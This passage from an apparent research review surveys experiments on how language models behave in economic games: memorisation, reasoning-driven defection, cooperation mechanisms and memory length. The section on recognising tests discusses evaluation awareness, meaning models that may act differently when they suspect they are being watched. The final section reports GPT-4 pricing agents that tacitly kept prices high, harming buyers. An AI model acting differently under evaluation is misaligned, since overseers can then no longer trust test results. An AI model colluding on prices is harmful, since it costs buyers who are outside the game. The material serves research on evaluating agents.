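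The swapped captions also affect the paper's conclusions. Georgousis and colleagues conclude that new names made models more cooperative towards the programs. But if each set of results is matched to the payoffs it fits, most models' behavior hardly changed when only the names changed, and the extra cooperation appeared with the Stag Hunt payoffs. Mistral Large is an exception, because its score against its copies fell after the renaming in all nine combinations of prompts.

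### What five matches can show

One early defection can decide the rest of a 16-round match, so the rounds aren't 16 separate pieces of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4's average of 84 points in the Stag Hunt and the reported spread fit four matches of 96 points and one of 38. If a second match had also scored 38, the average would have been about 73.

Even five perfect matches prove little on their own, because a model that failed to cooperate in 45 percent of its matches would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through five without a failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record is more convincing because the model cooperated fully with copies of itself under every prompt. The change in Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking is also too large and too consistent across prompts to dismiss as chance. But Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking fell from 49 to 41 points after the renaming, which is well within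 the normal variation between matches. The experiment can detect large shifts in behavior, but it can't rank the models precisely or rule out small effects of the names.

### When the textbook answer is wrong

Rock-paper-scissors is a good test of remembered solutions because no move is kinder than another. In the ordinary game, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the points at stake when paper meets rock. This makes paper more attractive and scissors a better reply, so the equilibrium shifts to 60 percent scissors and 20 percent each of rock and paper.

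Many of the models still played each move about equally often. They may have been repeating a remembered solution, but equal thirds is also a natural choice for a player who can't calculate the new equilibrium. A tester could distinguish these explanations by asking the model to calculate each move's average payoff against a known opponent. If the model calculates the payoffs correctly but still plays equal thirds when another mix would clearly earn more, difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain its choices.

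An older test gave a similar result. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024), the researchers doubled the prize for beating rock with paper and spelled out the new payoffs in the prompt. The model wrote a short program much like the one it had written for the ordinary game.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) applies the same idea to games about cooperation and fairness. It changes the payoffs so that playing as people usually do is no longer advantageous. In its repeated dilemma, cooperating becomes the dominant action. In its ultimatum game, a player who rejects an offer gets a fixed 40 points instead of nothing, so a player who wants the most points should reject an offer of 37, which people would normally accept in the usual game.

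When a model plays both sides of the ultimatum game, it may never make the offers that would show whether it is remembering or calculating, so the researchers also presented each model with a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, repeating each offer 20 times. They classify a model as following the payoffs, following the script or mixed, according to the share of its decisions that fit the new payoffs. A model could also accept 37 points because it gives weight to the other player's payoff, so "following the script" doesn't always mean it is repeating a remembered answer.

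### Neutral labels, new numbers and new stories

The simplest precaution is to give the actions neutral labels and leave out the game's name. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) used A and B, so a model could recognise each game only by its payoffs. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used blue and yellow and did not mention prisons or crimes. Neutral labels remove the moral connotations of "cooperate" and the most obvious clue to the game. But a model could still recognise the payoffs, which in the second experiment were 4, 3, 1 and 0, nearly the standard set. A model may also prefer A to B whichever action it stands for, so testers need to switch the labels between runs.

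Changing the numbers makes a remembered set of payoffs less useful. For example, multiplying 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 7 and adding 3 gives 38, 24, 10 and 3, which game theory treats as the same game. But a model that knows the general pattern T > R > P > S can still recognise it.

Random payoffs are harder to recognise, but they can change the game by accident. Payoffs of 30, 11, 6 and 2 have the right order for a Prisoner's Dilemma, but two players who take turns exploiting each other would average 16 points each per round, more than the 11 they would get by always cooperating. A tester who counted every defection as uncooperative would misjudge these players. Random payoffs also vary the temptation to defect, so a change in the cooperation rate may be a reasonable response to the new numbers.

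A new cover story can hide a game's name and familiar description, but it also introduces relationships and expectations. These can matter more than the payoffs, as GPT-4's behavior towards friends and business rivals showed. If a model acts differently in the new story, the tester can't tell whether the story stopped it from recalling a solution or gave it a reason to treat its partner differently. Testing the same payoffs in several unrelated stories helps to separate these explanations.

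### Why a changed choice doesn't prove memorisation

The cleanest tests change one thing at a time. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) started with a named game whose prompt stated the equilibrium. The researchers then removed this hint, switched to a neutral description, rescaled the payoffs, and finally replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The larger of the four models cooperated in nearly every case until the last step. Once the actions were renamed, all four models switched to an unsteady mixture of the two.

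The change after relabelling shows that the models were sensitive to the words. They may have remembered the game, or they may have responded to the ordinary meaning of "cooperate", which requires no knowledge of game theory. They may also have found a game about circles and squares harder to follow. All three explanations predict a change, so the change alone does not show which is right.

Evidence for memorisation would be stronger if a model answered questions about the changed payoffs correctly but kept giving the textbook answer when it was no longer right. It would be stronger still if the same model played well in an invented game that was equally difficult but didn't resemble a famous one. The most direct evidence would come from comparing the choices of two models trained identically, except that one model's training data contained no texts about the game. This is expensive, but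 possible with small models.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason about repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas rather than recall answers. Its evidence is that models met new situations in its tournaments, especially against rival language models, that each developer's models had a recognisable style, and that the models' written reasons reflected what the opponent had done. The new situations rule out a memorised list of moves, but a remembered rule can also succeed against new opponents. Tit-for-tat, which a model may have read about many times, won Axelrod's tournaments without any reasoning. Different styles could come from different training, and a written explanation may not describe what produced the move.

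### Whether models name the game

Researchers can also check whether a model mentions the game it is playing. In *Framing the Game* (2025), Claude, Llama and GPT-4 models made choices in varied scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and explained each choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked whether each explanation mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma or game theory. Between 16.5 and 70.5 percent of the explanations did, depending on the model.

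These figures can't show how often a model recognised the game. A model may recognise it without mentioning it, or mention game theory only to justify a choice it has already made. For the same reason, a link between mentioning the game and defecting wouldn't prove that recognition caused the defection. A tester could learn more by naming the game in the prompt for a random half of the runs and comparing the model's choices between the two halves.

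*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways and compared how often models identified the game in their written reasoning with how well they played. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified it in every disguise. In one disguise, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named the game less often than several smaller models but played at least as well. Models can evidently play a disguised game well without naming it. But tic-tac-toe isn't an economic game and has objectively best moves, so the results are only weak evidence about whether recognising a Prisoner's Dilemma makes a model more or less generous.

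### Whether knowing a game is a defect

People who have studied these games use what they learned too. An economics student who knows the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't cheating by using that knowledge, and we wouldn't prefer a negotiator who had never heard of it. A model that recognises a familiar problem and applies a sound solution is doing what we want educated people to do.

This is a good reply if the tester wants to know how well the agent plays. Knowledge of a game is then a problem only if the agent applies it to the wrong game, and counterfactual games test for that. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and mostly cooperated in the Stag Hunt, so it passes this test at least roughly. A model that still plays rock, paper and scissors equally often after the stakes have changed may fail it, and an agent with the same habit could do badly in a real negotiation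 that only resembles a textbook case.

The reply is weaker if the tester wants to know whether the agent is cooperative or fair. A student who defects because the textbook says so shows what they learned, but not how they treat people when no textbook applies. The same is true of a model that cooperates because it has read that cooperation is admirable. Its knowledge isn't a fault, but it makes the game poor evidence of how the model acts in situations it doesn't recognise. To learn that, a tester needs to present the same choice in a task that doesn't look like a famous game.

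### Recognising the test

Even a game that a model has never seen can look like a test. Georgousis and colleagues' prompts begin by telling the model that it is playing a game and list the points for each outcome. Ordinary users rarely describe their problems that way. Neutral labels can make a prompt look more like a test, since choosing between blue and yellow for points resembles an experiment even more than a business decision does.

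Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. The classifiers scored above 0.7 for all six, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models process the two kinds of prompts differently, but not that they behave differently as a result.

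*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that recognising a test could bias the result in either direction. In an economic game, a model might cooperate to look good because it thinks someone is watching, or defect because it thinks the points have no real consequences.

The evidence that models act on this recognition is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes in openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), other researchers found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.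 The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

None of these experiments measured cooperation in economic games, so the size of the effect there is unknown. A tester could estimate it by giving an agent the same decision twice, once as a game with points and once within a routine task, such as dividing a delivery schedule between two firms. If the agent is much more generous in the game, its cooperation rate there poorly predicts how it will handle the schedule. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions also differ in their story, and the agent may suspect a test in both.

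## Models told to maximise their points: reasoning, defection and the rules of the game

In 2025, two groups of researchers found that language models built to reason before they answer often cooperate less than models that answer straight away. Neither group told the models to maximise their points. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues did give that instruction, and the newer models they tested nearly always defected in one-shot games, with or without reasoning. A model may therefore defect because of its reasoning, its instructions or its training. Testers need to separate these causes because they have different implications for anyone relying on the model.

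### Reasoning models that gave less

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) begins with a one-shot public goods game. Four players each have 100 points and either keep or contribute all of them. The game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among the players, so a contributor gets back only half of their own contribution. The prompt gave the model no goal. It contained these rules and a statement that everything else, including the best strategy and any future interaction, was uncertain.

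GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. It contributed much less often when the researchers made it write out its reasoning in steps first, and with 15 steps it contributed 33 percent of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut its cooperation by more than half.

GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The prompt contained no such instruction. The extra reasoning may have lowered cooperation by leading the model to adopt the goal of the self-interested player in game theory textbooks, not by improving its calculations.

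Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, each pair having one model with reasoning and one without, in 100 trials per game. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who received double. The dictator game column shows the average share of 100 points that the model gave away.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game | Dictator game |
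|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

The reasoning model was less generous in every comparison, but the size of the gap varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 defected almost every time even without reasoning, while Claude cooperated almost every time even with it. In three of the pairs, the models may also differ in other ways, because their developers trained and released them separately. Only the Claude comparison switches reasoning on and off within one model, and its gap in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 4 points. GPT-4o's results with written steps show that reasoning can have a large effect within a single model, but evidently not in every model.

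DeepSeek-V3's choices are also hard to explain as selfishness. It gave away half its points in the dictator game, where it got nothing in return, yet defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where its partner would have received double. An agent that dislikes unequal outcomes and expects its partner to defect would make both choices.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of GPT-4o agents kept cooperating, while groups of o1 agents cooperated about 20 percent of the time. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o contributed less and less. The more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned overall. A tester would therefore have ranked o1 above GPT-4o by payoff within mixed groups, but below it when comparing whole groups.

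The GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and the o1 groups 740. These figures appear to count only what a group gained above the points it could have kept, because four players who always contribute would gain exactly 4,000 by that measure. Including the points players received each round would bring the totals to about 7,900 and 4,700, a proportionally much smaller gap.

### Free-riding when agents can punish it

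People often sustain cooperation by punishing free-riders. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven copies of a model this option in a 15-round public goods game. In each round, every agent first joined one of two groups, then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split them among its members. Every agent also received another 20 tokens, which only members of one group could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent gave the other agent one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

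Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished anyone, and 40 if nobody contributed. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
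| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. People averaged 18.3 tokens in the experiment on which the researchers based the game, and Llama contributed slightly more.

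The results for o3-mini fit this pattern less well. o3-mini was the only model that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran at several levels of reasoning, and its average contribution rose with each level. They ran the highest level only once, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones isn't the same as measuring the effect of more reasoning.

Contributing more didn't always mean earning more. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution. GPT-4o earned 48.1 tokens, almost exactly what this formula gives. For o3-mini with high reasoning, the formula gives about 47.5, but the model earned only 37, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment probably explains the difference, since each token spent on it reduces the combined payoff of the punisher and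 the punished agent by four tokens.

The researchers deliberately left goals out of the prompt. But they asked each agent to reason deeply about the best strategy, and the agent's record of earlier rounds included its rank. A model could easily take "best" to mean earning the most points or finishing first, so a prompt can suggest a goal without stating one.

Li and Shirado suggest that models cooperate spontaneously because developers train them on human feedback that favors cooperation. They also speculate that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive tendency from poker programs, for which researchers first developed some of these techniques. Neither experiment tests these ideas.

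### When the prompt asks for points

Tewolde and colleagues told each model they tested to maximise its total points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each played every other model and itself in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game and a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

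In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they name the same number, both get that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. Both would get 5 by naming 5, but a player who expects the other to name 5 can get 6 by naming 4. A player who expects 4 does better by naming 3, and so on down to 2.

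The last game was a trust game. An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, while the partner decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the investor cooperates and the partner doesn't, the investor gets nothing and the partner gets 20.

In one-shot play, the newer models nearly always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash when it had to answer without reasoning. Qwen3-30B isn't a reasoning model, but it was prompted to think step by step, so it is a weaker test of whether models defect without reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games but free-rode about 80 percent of the time in the public goods game.

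Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their points because the games are dilemmas only if players care solely about points. They also wanted to know whether selfish agents would cooperate under different rules. Developers can make models more cooperative by giving them prosocial personas, but that depends on developers and users wanting cooperative agents.

Telling a model to maximise its points changes how its defection should be interpreted. In one answer, Gemini 3 Flash calculated that if it cooperates with probability p and the other player with probability q, its expected payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 2q + 1 − p. It can't control q, so it should set p to zero, which means always defecting. It also called the game a "classic Prisoner's Dilemma", although the prompt left out the name and labelled the actions A0 and A1. Given its goal, Gemini's reasoning was correct.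 A model that cooperated here would have misunderstood the game or disobeyed the instruction.

GPT-4o had the highest cooperation rate of the six models, but its written reasons give no sign that it was the kindest. Some of its cooperation may have come from random choice. In some answers, it recognised that one action was dominant but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Hardly any answers from any model mentioned trust or the common good, and the few that did came from Gemini with reasoning.

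Knowing that models obey such an instruction is still useful, because companies may well tell their agents to get the best price or win the contract. These results suggest that many models would then give the other side's interests little weight. But the results are evidence of how models follow instructions, not of how much weight they would give the other player if left to decide for themselves.

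### Comparing prompts with and without the instruction

Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as Tewolde and colleagues' version, multiplied by 100. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 percent of Li and Shirado's trials, where the prompt stated no goal, but only about half the time when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its points. The instruction may explain the drop, but the prompts also differed in other ways. Tewolde and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, which lowered GPT-4o's cooperation in the public goods game even without a stated goal. They also let the model answer with probabilities and didn't describe cooperating as giving points to a partner.

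Models can defect without being told to maximise their points. In Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and both DeepSeek models mostly defected without that instruction. Models given the instruction don't always defect. In the 16-round games with changed payoffs, several cooperated in every round with copies of themselves, although repeated play gives even a selfish player reasons to cooperate. The FAIRGAME experiments did vary the instruction, and agents told to be selfish exploited cooperative ones in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

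A tester could separate these influences by giving one model the same one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with instructions to maximise its own points, with instructions to maximise the joint total, and with no stated goal. Each version would be run with and without reasoning. If the model defects only when told to maximise its own points, it is probably following the instruction. If it also defects with no stated goal, it may have adopted a selfish goal by itself. If it defects even when told to maximise the joint total, it has probably misunderstood the game.

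### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which rule changes would lead these point-maximising agents to cooperate. They compared four, which they call mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts.

Repetition can sustain cooperation through permanent retaliation, the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and always defecting from then on. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who defects against it gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round. With a continuation probability of δ, the expected number of later rounds is

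δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

Defecting brings no net benefit if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. This requires δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so δ must be at least one half, the same threshold as with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. For any Prisoner's Dilemma, the same steps give a threshold of (T − R)/(T − P). The threat of retaliation is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

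The researchers set δ to 0.8, so a player could expect four more rounds. Cooperating throughout is then worth 10 points and defecting is worth 7. The agents saw only the last three rounds, but that's enough for permanent retaliation, because each new defection means they will still see one in the next round.

Under reputation, agents change partners every round and see their new partner's recent games. In one version, they also see the history of that partner's earlier partners, which can help them tell whether the partner defected to exploit a cooperator or to punish a defector.

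Under mediation, players can let a third party choose for them. A good mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives the following payoffs:

| Player's own points | Other delegates | Other cooperates independently | Other defects independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
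| **Player cooperates independently** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Player defects independently** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player delegates too. This can fail if the mediator is poorly designed. For example, if it also cooperates on behalf of a player who delegates alone, the other player can earn 3 points by defecting.

A contract requires players to transfer points to each other when they take certain actions. Suppose anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, a player now gets 2 points for cooperating and only 1 for defecting. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2 points, all from the other player's transfer, and defecting earns 1, since the two transfers cancel out. Cooperation is now the dominant action, as it would be with any transfer above 1 point.

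The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, and the players then voted on the proposals. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium, if repeated games are likely enough to continue. But joint defection is still an equilibrium, so we can't tell from the theory what the models will do.

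### What the models did under each rule

The table below shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The values for each game are calculated from the averages that Tewolde and colleagues report. The last column shows the result after simulated selection among the models, which the researchers did not run for reputation.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
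|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

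Contracts worked best on average, but repetition worked better in the trust game. Repetition helped much less in the public goods game, perhaps because a player who punishes one free-rider by no longer contributing also hurts the third player, who may have done nothing wrong.

Reputation had the weakest effect, and the models responded to it in puzzling ways. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with those who had no record yet. When agents saw only their partner's own record in the Prisoner's Dilemma, raising the chance of further rounds from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32, even though a higher chance should encourage cooperation.

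A high average can also hide an unequal result. With contracts in the public goods game, the models averaged 1.44 points, and the highest possible group average was 1.5. But Qwen averaged 1.78 while Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, and Claude's average is very uncertain. Still, contracts move points between players, so some can lose even when the group does well.

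### Why selection favored cooperation

In the simulation, the models don't change, but users gradually switch to the ones that earn the most. All six models start with equal shares of the population. In each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more than average against the current population gain share, and the others lose it.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector always earns 1 point more than a cooperator facing the same population, so selection removes the cooperators. Repetition can reverse this. Suppose that a share x of players follow permanent retaliation and the rest always defect, with δ at 0.8. These are the expected totals:

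| Player's expected points | Against a retaliator | Against a constant defector | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retaliator** | 10 | 4 | 4 + 6x |
| **Constant defector** | 7 | 5 | 5 + 2x |

Retaliators earn more than defectors if x is above one quarter. Their share then grows, so they meet each other more often and earn even more. Something similar probably happened among the language models. GPT-4o usually earned the fewest points under these mechanisms, so it lost share to models that cooperated when cooperation earned more points.

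If retaliators start below one quarter of the population, the same process removes them and only defectors remain. The final scores near 1 therefore depend on the models that Tewolde and colleagues started with, as well as on the mechanisms. The simulation also can't introduce new models, such as one trained to exploit badly written contracts.

### Comparing rules instead of characters

Telling models to maximise their points makes these games poor evidence of the models' character, but it helps in comparing the rules. The average score rose from 0.07 to 0.80 with contracts, while the models, their goal and the underlying game stayed the same. Differences in the models' dispositions can't explain that rise, so someone designing a marketplace for AI agents could learn from it without knowing the agents' dispositions.

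The comparison is imperfect because each mechanism came with its own prompt, and some are harder to understand than others. Contracts require someone who can enforce payments, and mediation requires someone who can carry out delegated moves. Repetition needs neither, so a designer may prefer it despite its lower score.

### Longer memories

The designer of a system also decides how much of the game's history agents can see. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer history often reduces cooperation, although it might be expected to help, since agents can respond only to defections they know about.

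They had copies of seven openly available models play the same four types of game for up to 500 rounds. The agents knew that each round had a 99 percent chance of leading to another, and the prompt told them to aim for long-term cumulative reward. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. The table shows cooperation rates for some of the models:

| Model and game | No rounds visible | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
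|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |

A short record helped in all five cases, but a long one undid most of the benefit in two of them. Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. They count a combination as immune only if cooperation stayed at 95 percent or higher, so the 18 include small declines such as Mistral-7B's in the trust game. The effect depends on the game as well as the model. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see at least one earlier round, but it almost stopped contributing to the public good when it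 could see 80 rounds.

The instruction to maximise points doesn't explain defection here, because with so many rounds likely to follow, an agent that wants long-term reward has a strong reason to keep cooperation going. When Gemma-3-12B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 51 percent with two visible rounds to 10 percent with 80, its average reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. A model that followed the instruction well would have avoided this loss.

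Unforgiving play is a likely explanation. Suppose two agents retaliate permanently after any defection, but each defects by accident in 1 percent of rounds. The chance of at least one accident is about 18 percent in ten rounds and almost 100 percent in 500. GPT-4's failure to forgive a single defection would therefore do far more damage in a long relationship than in the ten-round test that revealed it. An agent that sees the last 80 rounds also keeps seeing an accident long after an agent that sees only the last two could have forgotten it.

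Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the record mattered or only its length. They kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, which is good evidence that the models were responding to past defections and not just struggling with long prompts.

Removing written reasoning often reduced the decline as well. When shown 80 earlier rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round if it answered directly, but in only 7 percent of rounds if it reasoned first. Reasoning lowered Llama's cooperation more in this game than in the others, so the result isn't typical. But it shows that the effect Li and Shirado found in one-shot games can also appear in long ones, where defecting is usually a mistake even for a selfish player.

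Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 percent in that game and from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game, which was not part of the training. The researchers see this as evidence that planning ahead protects cooperation. But 98 percent of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever its partner does. Pairing it with a program that always defects would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that plans ahead should soon stop cooperating with such a partner.

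## Price-setting agents: when cooperation harms people outside the game

Scores in economic games usually count only what the players earn. That is fine if the game affects nobody else, but players can also cooperate in ways that harm people outside the game. Sellers who agree not to compete on price are the standard example, and some companies now use language models to set prices.

### Two sellers in a Prisoner's Dilemma

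Suppose two sellers offer similar products and each can charge a high or a low price. In this invented example, the numbers stand for what each side gains:

| | Seller A | Seller B | Buyers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the high price | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| A high, B low | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| A low, B high | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Both charge the low price | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

The sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating means keeping the price high, which economists call collusion when sellers do it together. If both sellers switch from low to high prices, their joint payoff rises from 2 to 6, but buyers lose 6 points, so the total for everyone falls from 10 to 8.

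An agent that values the other seller's points as much as its own would collude, but one that values the buyers' points equally too would charge the low price, because that raises the total from 8 to 9 if the other seller's price is high and from 9 to 10 if it is low. The second agent's cooperation rate would be zero, the same as a selfish agent's.

The story behind the prisoner's dilemma also involves outsiders. Two suspects cooperate by refusing to confess, which is good for them but not for the victims of their crime.

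### GPT-4 as a seller

Simple learning programs can keep prices high without being told to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied programs that use Q-learning, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, its rivals punished it for a time, and then the programs gradually returned to cooperation. But such programs need long and costly training, so it was unclear whether firms would use them.

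Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents, one for each of two competing firms, set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them how demand depended on prices or that their competitor was also a computer program.

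Each unit cost 1 to produce. Leaving aside changes of currency unit, a firm charging p₁ against a competitor charging p₂ sold

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units. The 1 at the end represents people who buy from neither firm. In a single round, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, which serves as the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The table below gives the profits at these two prices, calculated from the formula. It also gives the buyers' benefit compared with buying nothing, which in this kind of market is 25 times the natural logarithm of the bottom half of the fraction.

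| Prices | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Buyers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1.92 | 34 | 34 | 33 | 101 |
| 1.92 and 1.47 | 12 | 37 | 59 | 108 |
| Both 1.47 | 22 | 22 | 72 | 116 |

If the firms could choose only between the competitive price and the monopoly price, they would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and joint cooperation would again lower the total. Out of 100 potential buyers, about 6 buy nothing at the competitive price and about 27 buy nothing at the monopoly price, although many of these people would have paid more than the product cost to make.

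Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, here called the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The profit prompt added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt allowed risky or aggressive experiments and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned collusion or retaliation.

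Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. With the profit prompt, they were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. Agents with the profit prompt also said, in 20 out of 20 trials, that a lower price would sell more, so the undercutting prompt didn't work by teaching GPT-4 something new.

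When the two firms used different prompts, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. It would rank higher on payoff, and buyers would prefer it, but it would rank lower on cooperation.

### Why prices stayed high

The agents' notes suggest one reason. Of the 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and had it set its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain why the price moved in opposite directions, so the plans probably influenced prices, though only slightly.

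Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of retaliation. With the profit prompt, an agent charged about 0.01 less after a round in which its competitor's price was 0.10 lower, compared with only 0.002 less with the undercutting prompt. They consider this consistent with agents rewarding high prices and punishing low ones.

But undercutting would still be profitable against a reaction this weak. Suppose a firm permanently cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.65, and its competitor reacts as the profit-prompt agents did on average. The competitor's price would settle at about 1.87, and by the demand formula the first firm would earn about 39 per round instead of 34. The agents may have reacted more strongly to large cuts than the average suggests, or they may have been avoiding a price war that wouldn't have happened.

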